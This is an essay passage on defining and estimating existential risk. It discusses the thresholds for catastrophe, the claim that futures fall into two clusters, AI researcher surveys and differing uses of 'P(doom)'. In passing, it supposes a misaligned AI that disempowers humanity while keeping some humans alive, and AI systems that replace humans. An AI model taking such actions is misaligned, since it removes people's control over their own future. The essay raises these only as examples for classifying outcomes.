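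A commenter on Dickens's essay noticed that Bostrom and Ord had apparently already included disappointing futures in their estimates, and asked whether that skewed the conclusion. It might, because the same futures could be counted twice. If 20 percentage points of Ord's 50% are shortfalls, for example, then adding a separate 20% for disappointing futures double-counts them. Subtracting them from the 50% leaves 30% for catastrophe and 20% for disappointing futures, which supports the claim that the two are of similar size. The mistake therefore does not necessarily hurt Dickens's argument, but it can't be corrected from the published figures.

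Readers may also mistake an estimate that covers both outcomes for an estimate of extinction alone. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, describes Ord's book *The Precipice* as an analysis of risks of human extinction and their comparative likelihood. Ord's estimates also cover worlds in which humanity survives, including "desired dystopias" that people choose and never recognize as failures. Convergence Analysis recommends that writers say "extinction" when they mean extinction.

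### When the benchmark is too demanding

Another commenter on Dickens's essay considered a strict benchmark, under which success means achieving more than 1% of the best future by one's own considered values. There are many plausible accounts of what makes a life flourish, and a universe arranged to suit one of them would probably score far below 1% on most of the others. Success would then have less than a 1% chance, and existential risk would be above 99%, even if humanity solves AI alignment, learns to cooperate and reflects for a long time. The commenter knew of few people who believed this and suspected that the argument had missed some steps.

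A reply suggested one such step, which is to divide space among the supporters of the competing accounts. With n accounts, each group would get at least about 1/n of what it wanted, provided the groups avoided destructive conflict and none hated what the others built. With 20 accounts, each group would get about 5%, which counts as escaping existential catastrophe if the threshold is 1% but as suffering one if it is 10%. A bargain that all 20 groups would welcome can therefore reduce existential risk from near certainty to zero or leave it unchanged, depending on a threshold that nobody has a good argument for.

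A different commenter objected to the word "catastrophe". On a scale where a year of experience for the billion happiest people alive in 2020 is worth 10^9 units of value, a future counts as astronomically good if it is worth more than 10^30. Such a future might fill the universe for billions of years with beings who flourish beyond anything we can imagine, and still be worth less than 1% of the optimum. The commenter thought it wrong to say that an existential catastrophe had occurred in that future before all the good things happened.

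Someone replied that if this verdict feels wrong, the feeling counts against the underlying moral theory. On the total view, extinction may be closer in value to the astronomically good future than that future is to the best one, and the term "existential risk" is supposed to capture what is at stake. This is a fair answer to readers who accept the total view, but other readers of a risk tally would take a 99% existential risk as a prediction of ruin.

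Ord avoids the problem by leaving his threshold vague, saying only that in an existential catastrophe the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains. Convergence Analysis would make this explicit by adding "the vast majority" of our potential to the definition. Vagueness does little harm in a definition meant to direct attention, but it can matter a great deal in a probability estimate. The forecaster in the table would move from 30% to 60% by interpreting "very little" broadly.

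### Whether futures fall into two groups

None of this would matter much if almost every future were either nearly worthless or nearly ideal, because a yes-or-no count would then give readers nearly all the information they needed. Suppose the earlier forecast were instead 10% extinction, 20% a future worth 1% of the best, and 70% a future worth 95%. Existential risk would be 30% for any threshold between 1% and 95% of the best, and also for a benchmark of half the expected value.

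Bostrom accepted this condition in his reply to Beckstead. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful if many plausible scenarios vary continuously between them. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this two-category claim Dichotomy. The precise version is that the difference human-originating life makes to the value of the universe clusters near zero and near some high value, and that no action open to us can move it outside those clusters. If that is true and we can change the chance of landing in each cluster, Maxipok follows, because improvements within a cluster are too small to matter.

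Two possible grounds for Dichotomy, a pull toward good values and a low ceiling on value, have the weaknesses described earlier. MacAskill and Assadi call the third Extremity of the Best. The best use of a given quantity of energy and matter may produce more than a thousand times as much value as an ordinary good use. If so, civilizations that didn't devote their resources to the best use would achieve close to zero value compared with one that did.

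The evidence on how much better the best experiences are than other good ones is thin and mixed. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epileptic seizures could be worth ten years of life. In one survey, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. MacAskill and Assadi also describe a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of one's life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and otherwise ten years of nothing worth having. Most people would probably choose the guarantee, and anyone who does so because it seems better doesn't regard the best possible experience as a thousand times better than their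 own best moments.

Human reactions may be a poor guide, though. Our ancestors faced stronger selection for terrible pain than for great joy, because an animal can lose everything in a minute but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Other kinds of minds might be capable of much greater joy. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the claim, which seems right.

Even if it is true, it does not establish Dichotomy, because different groups may divide the resources. If the groups that want to put resources to their best use control 30% of the reachable stars, and everyone else produces little of value, the future is about 30% as valuable as the best possible one. Their share could be anything from zero to 100%, and people today might be able to change it slightly.

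MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty. Someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a smooth spread of values should expect a mixture of the two, which puts plenty of probability in the middle. A defender could answer that theories that divide futures sharply deserve extra weight because more is at stake if they are true. But if a thousandfold gap between the best futures and the rest justifies extra weight, a gap of a hundred thousand justifies more, and a gap of ten billion more again, so the reasoning has no stopping point.

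One reader of the essay replied that dividing resources among a vast number of groups might help Dichotomy. Suppose 10,000 territories of equal size each have an independent 30% chance of becoming near-best, and the rest are worth nothing. The total will almost certainly be between 29% and 31% of the best, so surviving futures form a tight cluster well away from extinction. But territories settled from the same planet would hardly be independent, and anyone who could raise the 30% chance before the territories separated would move the whole cluster. A tally that counted losses of over half would also classify all these futures as catastrophes.

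Another reader proposed the weaker claim that most of the things that could become locked in, and that would predictably take us away from the best outcomes, would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would have been otherwise. They would therefore count as existential catastrophes. The reader accepted exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilization that uses it well and one that doesn't. The reader thought Maxipok should be judged as a rule of thumb, by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules.

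This weaker claim would be enough for a rough tally. If the forecaster's 50% chance of a shortfall consisted of 45 points for futures worth 4% of the best value and 5 points for futures worth 40%, existential risk would be 55% with the 90% threshold and 60% with the 50% threshold. Few readers would mind a five-point difference. However, the reader offered the claim as an intuition, and it seems least secure for gradual drift, which can stop at almost any point on the scale, whereas a dictator may ruin everything at once.

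### What recent forecasts ask about

Most new estimates of existential risk concern AI, and their wording varies. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Others answered one of two similar questions, and between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a probability above 10%.

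This wording avoids a theory of value by describing the outcome, but the outcomes it covers don't match either extinction in Greaves's sense or existential catastrophe. If AI systems replaced *Homo sapiens* and built a magnificent civilization, the outcome would count, though little of value might be lost. It would also count if people lived comfortably for millions of years with no say over their future, provided the respondent considered that severe enough. It would not count if humans stayed in charge while competition gradually destroyed everything they cared about. The 5% is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on existential risk from AI.

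*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the same question for an audience at Harvard. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, and the median fell in the 40–60% range. The paper attributes the difference from the researchers' 5% median largely to who chose to attend. It also mentions that the adapted question added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", that the audience answered in ranges instead of exact numbers, and that AI had progressed for more than two years. Surveys of different outcomes will be even harder to compare than these two, which used nearly the same wording.

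Writers also use "P(doom)" for different probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) uses it for the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, while Cappelen (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, uses it for the chance that AI will destroy humanity. If a misaligned AI kept some humans alive, as we keep giant pandas, that would be an existential catastrophe according to *Beyond Existential Risk*, but the AI would arguably not have destroyed humanity.

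Definitions don't explain every disagreement, however. The 2025 survey cites Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. No choice of threshold is likely to reconcile them. The survey found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried, which suggests that much of the dispute is about what AI will do. Defining the outcomes more clearly would make it easier to tell how much of the dispute is about that.

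### Reporting the outcomes separately

The obvious remedy is to give each outcome its own estimate. Arepo recommends asking separately how much future life there will be and how good it will be.

Greaves describes a technique that would help with the wording, which is to replace part of an evaluative definition with a description that picks out the cases its user considers most important. For drift, the description might be "civilization survives, but beings who spend anything on art, play or friendship permanently hold less than 1% of its resources". Forecasters could give this a probability without agreeing on how bad it would be. However, whoever writes the description uses their own values to choose it, and someone with other values may think that it misses what matters.

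She is not convinced that a purely descriptive definition would be better overall. With a descriptive definition, people with different values agree about which events count as existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are. An evaluative definition settles how bad an existential catastrophe is, so the disagreement is about which events qualify. She sees no clear advantage for discussion either way. For published probabilities, though, a descriptive definition has an advantage, because two forecasters' numbers then refer to the same event and can be compared or averaged.

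Separate lines also preserve information. A reader can calculate any of the totals from the four rows of the earlier forecast and substitute their own values for the 4% and the 40%, but can't recover the rows from the total of 30% alone. Another forecaster might reach 30% by giving extinction a 28% chance and ruinous drift 2%, and would presumably recommend very different work.

The reply is that people ignore outcomes that estimates leave out. Dickens found almost no discussion of disappointing futures in 2020, and a funder whose mission is to reduce existential risk may never look at a separate table of shortfalls. This is a strong argument against publishing only the chance of extinction, but it doesn't favor a combined total, which can also hide drift. Ord's 50% may include a great deal of drift, and nobody can tell how much from the total.

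MacAskill and Assadi suggest that people choose what to work on from a wider category, "grand challenges", meaning events around which our decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. In the earlier forecast, cutting the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9% would just qualify, and so would raising the value of the large-shortfall outcome from 40% to 41% of the best value. The category covers both extinction and shortfalls without calling shortfalls catastrophes. But it can't replace a probability for each outcome, because it is a category of problems to work on and still needs a theory of value and a threshold.

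Readers will often want a single figure. A forecaster can give one and say which outcomes it counts, for example "30%, counting every future that loses over 90% of the best feasible value". Readers then know which other estimates they can compare it with.

Drift is a cause, whereas extinction is an outcome, so the risk from drift can be split between lines of the table. Bostrom's two endpoints, the economy without conscious beings and the world of joyless laborers, fall on different lines. A forecaster might think that drift accounts for 3 of the 10 percentage points for extinction and all 20 for the ruinous future. The total risk from drift would then be 23%, which neither line shows. To show it, the table would need a row for each outcome and a column for each cause.
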